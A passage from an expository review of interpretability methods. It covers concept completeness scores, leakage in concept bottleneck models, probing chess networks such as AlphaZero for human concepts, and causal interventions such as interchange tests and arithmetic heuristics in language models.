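where A_concepts is the accuracy with the rebuilt activations, A_network is the accuracy of the intact network and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. This is the general completeness ratio, with chance as the floor and the intact network as the ceiling. If the network is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task and the rebuilt version 80%, the score is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

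All three accuracies are measured against the true label, even though Yeh and colleagues present the score as a measure of how well concepts explain the model's predictions. The score can therefore exceed 1 if the trained map corrects some of the network's mistakes. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) drops the threshold from the formula but keeps the true label. Other researchers compare the rebuilt output with the model's own output, which comes closer to measuring fidelity.

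In one experiment, Yeh and colleagues explained a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8%. As with the jet classifiers, similar accuracy doesn't show how often the original network and the concept-based version agree. They might disagree on anywhere from 1.2% to 21.2% of the reviews.

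An algorithm, rather than a film critic, found these concepts by searching for directions with a high completeness score. The researchers then interpreted each concept from the phrases that matched it best. Two were mostly negative, with frequent words such as "worst" and "not", and two were mostly positive. Adding five phrases from the first concept to the end of every test review lowered the network's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, so the network does respond to such phrases. But the trained map receives many more than four numbers per review, because each concept gets a separate score for every ten-word passage.

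An expert's list can also contain most of the right concepts and still have a completeness of 0. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that works like a parity check. Suppose its answer depends on whether the number of heads among ten coin flips is odd. A list of all ten flips has a completeness of 1, but a list of any nine has a completeness of 0, because the last flip decides the answer.

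### Random directions as a control

The 2022 chapter suggests that users label more concepts if the score is too low. The trouble is that adding almost any direction can raise it. Take a layer with only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two arbitrary directions that give the scores

s₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ and s₂ = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

The original activations can be recovered exactly, since a₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ and a₂ = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂. Similarly, 512 independent directions allow perfect reconstruction of a layer with 512 activations, whatever they mean. The threshold in the original version of the score removes some of this information, but the later version has no such protection against reconstruction from meaningless directions.

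*VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that when a linear classifier uses random directions to imitate one trained on the full layer, its expected squared error falls linearly with the number of directions and reaches zero when there are as many directions as the layer has dimensions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) adds that activations often vary along far fewer dimensions than the layer has, so fewer directions may be enough. If all activations lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional layer, for example, 50 random directions generally suffice.

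Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested this on photographs from 100 classes. They projected a fixed network's activations onto concept directions and trained a new classifier on the concept scores. The classifier did only marginally better with meaningful concepts than with the same number of random directions. Yeh's procedure instead keeps the network's own final layers and trains the map into them. But in both procedures, a trained component can learn to undo the projection.

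A completeness score therefore needs to be compared with the score from equally many random directions, given the same threshold and training. Yeh and colleagues don't report this comparison for the film reviews. In a made-up example where an expert's concepts scored 0.95 and random directions averaged 0.90, completeness measured from the random baseline would be only (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 50%.

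Concept directions that outperform random ones may still not represent the concepts they are labelled with. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activations vary most, and these can preserve much more information than random directions without corresponding to anything an expert would recognise. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under very strict conditions, the principal components maximise a squared-error version of the completeness score.

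To check the meaning of concept directions directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square. An object's shape, colour and texture determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. They learned concept directions from several kinds of examples, then classified the images with two classifiers. One learned from data how to use the concept scores, and the other applied the correct rule for combining the concepts.

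| Examples used to learn the concepts | Concepts judged correctly | Accuracy, learned classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images from the task, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Very different images, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Images from the task, labels from the model CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
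| Images from the task, labels from the model Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was nearly perfect every time, even when the correct rule did little better than the 2.8% expected from guessing. Random label errors did almost no harm because they tend to cancel out. The two labelling models made systematic errors, which carried over into the directions. Grounding DINO mostly failed to detect concepts that were present. Any one object lacks most of the possible colours, shapes and textures, which is probably why getting 85% of the concepts right was still useless for identifying it.

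### Leakage

Graded concept scores can make an expert's list of concepts look sufficient even when the concepts are irrelevant. This problem is best known from concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of expert concepts and then base their answer only on those predictions. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained one to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the data contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were false for every image and should have been useless, but the model was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

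It could do this because its concept predictions were probabilities. Some digits look more like a four than others do, so the probability of "four" varied with the digit even though the correct answer was always no. The second part of the model learned to use this variation. Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information beyond the concept itself.

Leakage can also hide a missing concept. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was yes if at least two were true. Knowing only two of the concepts allows an AUC of at most 0.875, but a bottleneck model with only those two reached 0.999. Because the model's two parts had trained together, its graded scores for the first two concepts also carried information about the third.

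In tests, three natural remedies each failed to stop information from leaking: training the concept predictor without using the final task, adding spare units to capture whatever the expert concepts lacked, and removing the correlations between concept scores.

A stronger remedy is to round each score to yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy down to about 50% on artificial data where the concepts were uninformative, as it should. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) goes further and treats leakage as impossible by definition if the concept predictor trains separately and passes on only yes-or-no values. But such values can still identify an input if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with random concepts, each of which only recorded on which side of an arbitrary boundary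 an image fell:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, yes-or-no values | Accuracy, graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Rounding removes the extra information in each score, but a list of 100 concepts still needs the comparison with random concepts. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) found that rounding substantially lowered the accuracy of a standard bottleneck model on bird photographs. Some of that loss may come from removing leaked information that should never have counted, and some from removing legitimate uncertainty about whether a concept is present.

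*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that models which represent each concept by a list of numbers tend to amplify leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. In a small comparison, a model that used lists scored 0.098 and a standard model scored 0.052. A third design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score can also mean that a model bypasses the concepts.

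*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) tests for leakage more directly. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or its class, and retrains the model. Any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The paper's own model shows no sign of leakage, while an older design that passes on continuous concept scores leaks strongly.

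When a program can compute the expert's rules, as with material in chess, researchers can also run the completeness procedure twice, once with the probes' readings and once with the exact values. If the readings reproduce the network's output much better than the exact values do, they probably carry information that isn't part of the rules.

### Dependence on the examples

The direction learned for a concept depends on the examples that define it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain a single network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. For each of 32 concepts, they learned one direction from each collection and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged only about 0.08,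 although the directions detected their concepts well within their own collections, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88.

Explanations in words changed just as much. A simple surrogate model fitted to the network's predictions linked "hockey arena" to grandstands, goals and ice rinks when it used ADE20k, and to playthings and roads when it used Pascal. The two datasets differ in content; for example, 12% of Pascal images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

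Schmalwasser and colleagues check this without any concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the example images from the task images by their activations. The more easily it succeeds, the less the concept directions should be trusted. In their tests on artificial images, this measure correlated at over 0.9 with the actual errors in the concepts.

Concepts can also be harder to learn than the answer they are supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to recognise from a standard network's activations than bathrooms were. Across one widely used set of concepts, the median average precision, adjusted for how common each item is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. This makes it doubtful that the network first detects a bathtub and then infers a bathroom. The evidence isn't conclusive,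 since some concepts may have scored badly because they had few labelled examples.

Adding concepts also makes an explanation harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to mark which concepts were present in an image and then guess which of four scenes the model had predicted. With 8 concepts, participants found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per image. With 32, they found 56.8% and took 46 seconds. They guessed the model's prediction correctly 63% to 65% of the time, barely better than the 60% achieved by people who had seen only example images for each scene.

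Given a choice of explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The researchers therefore suggest a limit of 32. The participants knew little about machine learning, and chess coaches might well manage more concepts in their own field. Even so, a list of several hundred concepts could be complete without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

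### A bound from reconstruction error

Many methods find concepts automatically by compressing a layer's activations into concept scores and rebuilding the activations from them. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (September 2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that good reconstruction limits how incomplete such concepts can be:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

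Each error is a root-mean-square difference over the same distribution of inputs. The reconstruction error compares the rebuilt activations with the originals. The fidelity error compares the network's output from the rebuilt activations with its normal output. The completeness error is the smallest difference from the normal output that any function of the concept scores could achieve. None of the three errors uses the true labels.

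The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and running the remaining layers is one possible function of the concept scores, and the best function can't do worse. The second assumes that a change in the activations never changes the output of the remaining layers by more than L times the size of that change. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the fidelity error is at most 0.2. All the errors must also be finite. If the reconstruction is perfect, the completeness error is zero even without the assumption about L.

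For a single numerical output, the completeness error determines the maximum R² of a surrogate that uses only the concept scores, in the same way as for one that uses only the rules' values.

The bound can be much larger than the actual error. Kůr and colleagues tested it on an image classifier, using five methods of finding concepts and 5 to 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that had little effect on the output, whereas L is based on the direction with the largest effect. A large reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that concepts are incomplete. The first inequality was much tighter, since training a new function of the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9%.

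The result doesn't apply directly to a set of expert probes, because probes only read concepts and don't reconstruct the layer. The map in Yeh's procedure could provide the reconstruction, since it turns concept scores back into activations. The bound would then hold for an expert's directions, but also for random ones. With as many independent directions as the layer has dimensions, the reconstruction error can be zero and the guarantee perfect. Kůr and colleagues accept that a separate evaluation is needed to determine whether concepts mean anything to people.

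### Coverage of an Othello board

Sparse autoencoders are among the methods that find directions automatically. They rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry will correspond to something people can recognise. Testing this requires a list of things the entries ought to represent, which is available for the board game Othello because the state of the board is known exactly at every move.

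Cao, Hindupur and Ba (November 2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used such a test on OthelloGPT, a small network trained to predict moves from lists of earlier moves. The test, which comes from Adam Karvonen and colleagues, uses 192 properties. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold a disc of the player to move, or hold an opponent's disc. For every property, the test finds the single dictionary entry that tracks it best, measured by

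F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the property holds when the entry is active, and recall is how often the entry is active when the property holds. Coverage is the average of these best F1 scores, all computed with the same activation threshold.

This average is taken over the expert's list and doesn't involve the network's output, so, like any coverage score, it can be high while most of the network remains unexplained. Completeness could also be high while coverage is low, if entries that match no single square together hold everything needed to predict the moves.

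The same test suite includes a measure that is closer to completeness. It replaces the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measures how much of the network's ability to predict the next move remains. The ceiling is the intact network's performance, and the floor is its performance with the activations set to zero. Zeroing a layer can make predictions worse than a sensible guess, so this floor can inflate the score. The reconstruction also uses every dictionary entry, including those that match nothing on the expert's list.

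Cao and colleagues point out that the coverage calculation leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by 192, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.667. The best dictionaries scored about 0.5, which is about three-quarters of that maximum. The researchers kept the uncorrected values so that their results would remain comparable with earlier work.

Even a corrected score measures the dictionary more than the network. A linear probe on the same layer identified the contents of squares with 99.4% accuracy, so the layer did contain the information. Cao and colleagues also compared how well the labelled entries of eight types of dictionary, each with roughly the same number of entries active at once, could jointly rebuild the board. The F1 scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, although the network and the list of properties stayed the same.

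## Human chess knowledge in chess-playing networks

The Othello test compares a network with facts about the board, whereas chess allows a comparison with expert judgement, because programmers spent decades turning players' rules of thumb into code. The hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8 has separate functions for material, mobility, king safety and other qualities, so it can serve as a ready-made set of heuristics. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so any match between its concepts and human ones cannot be explained by human influence on its training data.

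Stockfish 8 combines twelve main terms. Besides the coach's three, they cover imbalance, threats, space, passed pawns (those that no enemy pawn can stop) and the placement of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Some terms are intricate; king safety, for example, depends on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, how well pawns shelter it, and several other factors. For each term, Stockfish subtracts Black's value from White's and blends a middlegame version with an endgame version according to the phase of the game.

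McGrath and colleagues used AlphaZero's activations to predict the concepts these functions compute, which bears on coverage. They also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's score, which bears on completeness. Most of their published numbers concern coverage.

### Reading the concepts from AlphaZero's activations

The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from a large archive of human games and removed duplicate positions. For each numerical concept, they trained probes on 100,000 positions, used 30,000 more to choose the probes' settings, and tested the probes on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. This left 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept.

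McGrath et al. trained a probe for each concept and each layer, at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps. Each probe was a linear or logistic regression with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero, so it could use only a small part of a layer's activations. The results show what the network had learned, when and in which layer.

In a third control, besides the raw board and the untrained network, the probes had to predict random numbers. They scored zero everywhere, so the other probes did not succeed just because a layer has enough activations to fit anything.

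The raw-board control can miss information that is linearly available in the network's inputs. The difference in material, for example, is a weighted sum of those inputs, with a pawn counted as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. An ordinary linear regression could compute it perfectly from the raw board, but the penalised probes succeeded only with the activations of a trained network. For some concepts, an improvement over the raw board may therefore mean only that the network represents the information in fewer numbers.

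From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes could predict Stockfish's total score, which combines all twelve terms, after ten layers with an R² above 0.75, compared with a very low R² early in training. Probes could also accurately detect whether a player could capture the enemy queen. They could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and this became easier from layer to layer throughout the network, which suggests that later layers were still computing the consequences of possible moves. A second training run gave similar results.

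The probes predicted other concepts poorly, and most of these involved pawns. The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop was hard to predict from any layer, and scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may partly explain the low scores for pawn concepts, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe may need many activations to track them. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores pawn structure.

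Linear probes could read some concepts, including threats and Stockfish's version of material, in early layers but less well in later ones. The network may use this information in a calculation and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. For material, the network may also weight the pieces differently from Stockfish, since Stockfish's term includes adjustments for the position. The simple difference in piece values became easier to read in deeper layers.

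For most concepts, the scores stopped rising at about the tenth of the 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute things not on their list. They also split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without expert labels, and could not explain most of the patterns in later layers. These unexplained patterns suggest that the list is incomplete, but don't show how much is missing.

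### Predicting AlphaZero's score from the concepts

In the other direction, the researchers fitted this formula to the network's score:

v̂ = tanh(w₁ · material + w₂ · imbalance + w₃ · mobility + w₄ · king safety + w₅ · space + w₆ · threats + b)

The researchers divided each concept by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable, and refitted the formula at successive stages of AlphaZero's training. Before training, no weight was distinguishable from zero. The weights for material and space were the first to become distinguishable, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but grew substantially only from about 32,000. The preprint, by contrast, had described space as emerging late, with a fairly low weight. The published results cover three training runs.

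A simpler version used only the differences in the number of each type of piece. After 128,000 steps, its weights were close to the values that beginners learn. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) cites the values DeepMind derived from AlphaZero in 2020 by a similar method. With a pawn set at 1, a knight was worth 3.05, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached a similar account of the order of learning by watching games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before he saw the other results. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version, which he thought misjudged material in complex positions. He thought the main advance between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. AlphaZero used search in these games, so they support the order of learning but not the formula's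 account of the network's score.

None of this shows how much of the score the six concepts explain. The researchers tested the formula on held-out positions, but neither the preprint nor the main text of the published article gives its R² or any other measure of fit. AlphaZero's network always gives the same score to the same input, so that R² would have been a completeness score.

The 0.75 for Stockfish's total score cannot take its place. Suppose a layer holds two independent quantities, a and b, with equal variance. Stockfish's score is a, and the network's score is a + 3b. A probe can read Stockfish's score from the layer with an R² of 1. But a accounts for only one tenth of the variance in the network's score, so a surrogate that uses only Stockfish's score has an R² of 0.1. Conversely, if the network's score were a and Stockfish's were a + 3b, Stockfish's two terms together could explain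 the network's score completely, even if the network had never computed b.

The size of the weights doesn't show how much of the variation in the network's scores the concepts explain. An untrained network gives nearly every position the same score, so all the weights are close to zero. As training spreads the scores out, the weights grow, even if the share of the variation that the concepts explain stays the same. The order in which the concepts appear is more informative than the size of their weights, but it doesn't measure the variation they leave unexplained.

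The formula leaves out six of Stockfish's twelve terms, namely passed pawns and the five terms for the placement of particular pieces, so even a reported R² would have applied only to the other six. A fuller test could include all twelve, both with Stockfish's own weights and with refitted ones, and report balanced positions separately.

### Mismatches that are not missing knowledge

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest from the true value. They probed the tenth layer of the fully trained network and took the worst 0.05% of test positions, about 15 out of 30,000. The probe rated 12 of these as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

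The likely explanation is that the two programs search differently. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen, and White can recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the position as it stands, with White a queen down. This doesn't harm Stockfish's play, because its search goes deeper during exchanges and so accounts for the recapture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange and rely on the network's score. The network therefore has to account for the recapture itself, and the probe seems to have detected this in its activations. The published article presents this explanation as a hypothesis.

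When White is about to recapture in a queen trade, White is nine points down by piece values, but a human coach would count the recapture and treat the material as level. A surrogate that counts only the pieces on the board could therefore be badly wrong about AlphaZero's score, even though the coach and the network agree. The error would come from how the rule was coded, not from a gap in human chess knowledge. A researcher could avoid it by playing out exchanges before computing the rules, or by using only positions where no exchange is under way.

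The researchers examined this combination of concept, layer and training stage first, so they did not choose it for its striking result. But the result concerns only the most extreme errors. They expect that many of the other errors reflect failures of the probe, and the 12 positions can't show how much of the remaining error comes from exchanges.

Chance in training can also produce a mismatch. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two replies for Black equally good: moving a knight to f6 and moving a pawn to a6. Two of four AlphaZero training runs gave the knight move probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, and the pawn move 2.0% and 4.6%. The other two gave the knight move 5.5% and 7.7%, and the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%. Rules that rate the moves equally can't predict which one a particular network favours, so they are an incomplete account of that network, but the disagreement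 between networks isn't evidence that the experts have overlooked anything.

Finally, a network may evaluate equivalent positions differently. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board does not change the game. On a scale from −1 to 1, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. Equivalent boards have the same material and mobility, so a formula based only on those could not predict the differences.

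The effect on R² is probably small in ordinary games. If Leela scores two equivalent boards 0.1 apart, a rule that predicts the midpoint is off by 0.05 on each. Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from real games and compared Leela's score for each with its score when the players had swapped sides. The two scores differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. They tested Leela with a modest amount of search and found that more search made it more consistent, so the network by itself may be less consistent than these figures suggest.

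### Confounded and subjective concepts

A probe that predicts king safety well might be detecting something else that usually accompanies it. Testing on new positions doesn't reveal this if the two also occur together there. Ideally, a researcher would change one concept and hold the others fixed, but the rules of chess often prevent this. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack, where moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. Researchers can change activations instead, but this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

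Low scores are ambiguous too, especially for concepts that involve judgement. Stockfish's threats term combines the threats on the board with weights for how much each one matters. A probe may predict the term badly because the network doesn't represent the threats or because it weights them differently. A failure to represent threats is unlikely to fully explain AlphaZero's low score, because probes could predict specific threats, such as a possible queen capture, very accurately. Separating a broad concept's factual parts from its valuations would make low scores easier to interpret.

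The researchers also warn that Stockfish's evaluation is not equivalent to any grandmaster's judgement. Stockfish's functions are simplified versions of what players know, chosen partly because a program can compute them quickly. Even an R² of 1 would show only that the network contained the information in Stockfish's formula. A grandmaster might recognise far more of what the network does than the formula captures.

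### A network that plays without search

AlphaZero's network normally works with a search. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without one. The network has 18 layers and takes a text description of the position as input. The researchers trained probes for six strategic themes on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, using examples from a collection of 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by theme.

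They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start. Memorised openings are useless there, but the strategic ideas still apply. For this test, experts labelled 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each theme. These are the results for the most accurate type of probe, a linear one that uses few activations:

| Theme | Standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
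|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

The abstract describes a drop of 10% to 20% when probes trained on standard chess are tested on Chess960. The paper's results show smaller drops, from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three types of probe.

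Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. The network plays much worse in Chess960, which fits this view. But the drop may also come from the probes, which could have learned features that accompany a theme only in standard chess. Probes trained on Chess960 avoid that problem and did no better on average, but they had only 240 positions to learn from. The two sets of positions also had different labellers, and the Chess960 positions may be harder to classify.

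The themes became harder to read in deeper layers. A standard linear probe was about 70% to 85% accurate in layers 2 and 5, but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15, and guessing would presumably give about 50%. The researchers describe the later layers as increasingly "alien", but this goes further than the evidence, because a concept can become harder for a linear probe to read while still affecting the move. A more flexible probe might have found information stored in another form, but the one they tried was less accurate even in early layers, so its failure in later ones is weak evidence that the information was missing.

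High accuracy in the early layers is also hard to interpret because the researchers recorded the activations after adding the network's chosen move to its input. If the network had chosen to advance a pawn on the a-file, a probe for that theme could have got part of the answer from the move itself. The main results don't include a probe trained on the raw input, which would have shown how much the accuracy for each theme depended on the network's own processing.

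As with AlphaZero, these results measure what probes can detect in the network. The study doesn't use the six themes to predict the network's moves, so the 85% accuracy for central pawn play doesn't show how much of the network's play that theme explains.

### Hand-written against learned evaluation

Stockfish allows a direct comparison of expert rules and a network. In August 2020, its developers added a small neural network that could replace the hand-written evaluation within the same search. In one test of 60,000 games that Stockfish reported at the time, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. This is a score of 63%, or an advantage of about 93 points on the Elo scale of chess strength.

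The hand-written evaluation stayed in Stockfish unchanged until July 2023. When the developers removed it, they called it "probably the best of its class" (*Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux*, 2023; full explanation in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*). It made up about a quarter of the code, but removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by only about 2 Elo. By then, Stockfish used it only for positions that a difference in material had nearly decided, where its speed mattered more than its inaccuracy. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* lists the hand-written evaluation as about 250 Elo weaker than the network, a gap at which the stronger player would expect to score about 81%.

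The gap in playing strength shows that the expert terms, as Stockfish combined them, missed something that helps win games. If the old evaluation had ranked every position as the network did, switching to the network could have made the program stronger only by making it faster.

The 250 Elo rating gap can't be converted into a completeness score. An engine often chooses between moves with nearly equal values, so an evaluation could match the network closely in most positions and still lose many games through small differences. Two evaluations could also be equally strong and disagree often, as the jet classifiers did. The gap combines the effects of poor weights, missing interactions and missing concepts, and only the missing concepts would require anything new from an expert.

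Part of the gap may not involve chess concepts. The developers trained the 2020 network on the results of moderately deep searches, so it could learn to predict the outcome of an exchange that the hand-written functions left to the search. Changes in strength are also a poor measure of changes in knowledge, because better search and tuning can raise a program's rating even if its list of concepts stays the same. According to the Stockfish project, Stockfish 11, which still used the hand-written evaluation, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

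A more direct approach tests one expert rule against a modern engine's output. Tang and colleagues took about 12 million pieces in positions from grandmaster games and measured each piece's value as the change in Stockfish 17's evaluation when they removed it from the board. A small network given only a piece's type, colour and square predicted these values with an average error of 0.78 pawns. Adding a summary of the whole board reduced the error to 0.65.

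One of the study's examples compares two black bishops on the same square, one blocked by pawns and the other on an open diagonal. The simpler predictor valued both at 5.39 pawns, while the one given the whole board valued them at 4.53 and 9.50. The 16% reduction in average error probably understates how much the surroundings matter, since the better predictor was still far from perfect. The study doesn't report the error of a constant guess, so these figures don't give a completeness score either. They also include the effects of Stockfish's search, which looked 20 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately.

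The distinction between hand-written and learned evaluation has also become less clear, because people now choose some of the network's input features while training determines how much they count. When Stockfish's developers removed the old evaluation, they noted that the hope of using it to supply inputs for the network had not been realised. Stockfish 18 later added inputs that describe which pieces are under threat, which made the network's evaluations more accurate. Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. Finding threats in this network's activations would therefore be much less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero's, because Stockfish's network receives them as input.

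## Intervening on the network to see which rules it uses

A rule can predict all of a network's outputs, and a probe can read each step of the rule from the activations, without the network using the rule. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to write out. Their network adds three digits x, y and z, and has three units:

u₁ = x + y, u₂ = x + y + z, u₃ = z

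The network's output is u₂. A person might add the first two digits and then the third, and this rule predicts every output. A probe can read the rule's two intermediate quantities perfectly from u₁ and u₃, but neither unit affects the output. Researchers can see this from the weights in a network this small, but in a large one they have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

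### Removing and swapping activations

The simplest intervention is removal, also called ablation, which sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. With u₁ removed, the network above still outputs 6 for the digits 1, 2 and 3. A second network computes u₁ + u₃ and gives the same output as the first on every input, but setting its u₁ to zero changes its output for 1, 2 and 3 from 6 to 3.

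That shows u₁ matters in the second network, but not that it stands for x + y. Geiger and colleagues test whether it does with an interchange intervention, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. Suppose the researcher runs the second network on 8, 6 and 1, saves u₁, then runs it on 1, 2 and 3 with the saved value in place. If u₁ stands for the sum of the first two digits, the output should be 8 + 6 + 3 = 17, and it is. The first network would still output 6 after the same swap.

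Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the rule predicts. The rule has an R² of 1 for both networks, but its interchange accuracy is 100% for the second and only 6.7% for the first. The first network's accuracy is low because the prediction is correct only when the two inputs happen to have the same x + y.

Like fidelity, interchange accuracy can look high by default. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe a network that should answer yes only if two inputs, a and b, are both 1. It has two units:

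h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b, h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four possible inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ represents a and h₂ represents b. There are 32 possible swaps, and the network gives the predicted answer after 26 of them, an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. But the predicted answer is no for 24 of the 32, so a network that always answered no would score 75%. Only two of the eight swaps that should produce a yes do so, which is a quarter of the possible improvement over that baseline. The hypothesis fails because each unit also depends slightly on the other input. One further training step, designed to correct this, raised interchange accuracy to 100% without changing the network's answers when nothing is swapped.

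In larger networks, a quantity is often spread over many activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) rotates the activations before swapping, so that it can swap values along a direction instead of the value of a single unit. Sasaki and colleagues' replacement test on length comparisons was also a swap of this general kind.

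### Heuristics for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, each of which makes the answers that fit it slightly more likely, rather than by working digit by digit as children learn to. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers small enough for the model to read as single tokens, and only prompts it answered correctly.

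They first looked for the parts of the model that mattered. For each part, they replaced its activation with one from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from the original answer towards the other one. A few attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, had a large effect. So did the first feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, and the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model. Researchers call a set of parts that carries out a task a circuit. To check this one, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations and computed

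faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged)

The score is the model's raw score for the right answer divided by its highest raw score for any answer. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four arithmetic operations. About 200 neurons (single activations inside feed-forward layers) per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

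To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers plotted each one's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to a property of one number, such as being even. The researchers used such plots to list types of heuristics. A program then compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts each heuristic covers, and counted a match if the overlap was above 0.6. For each operation, it matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one heuristic.

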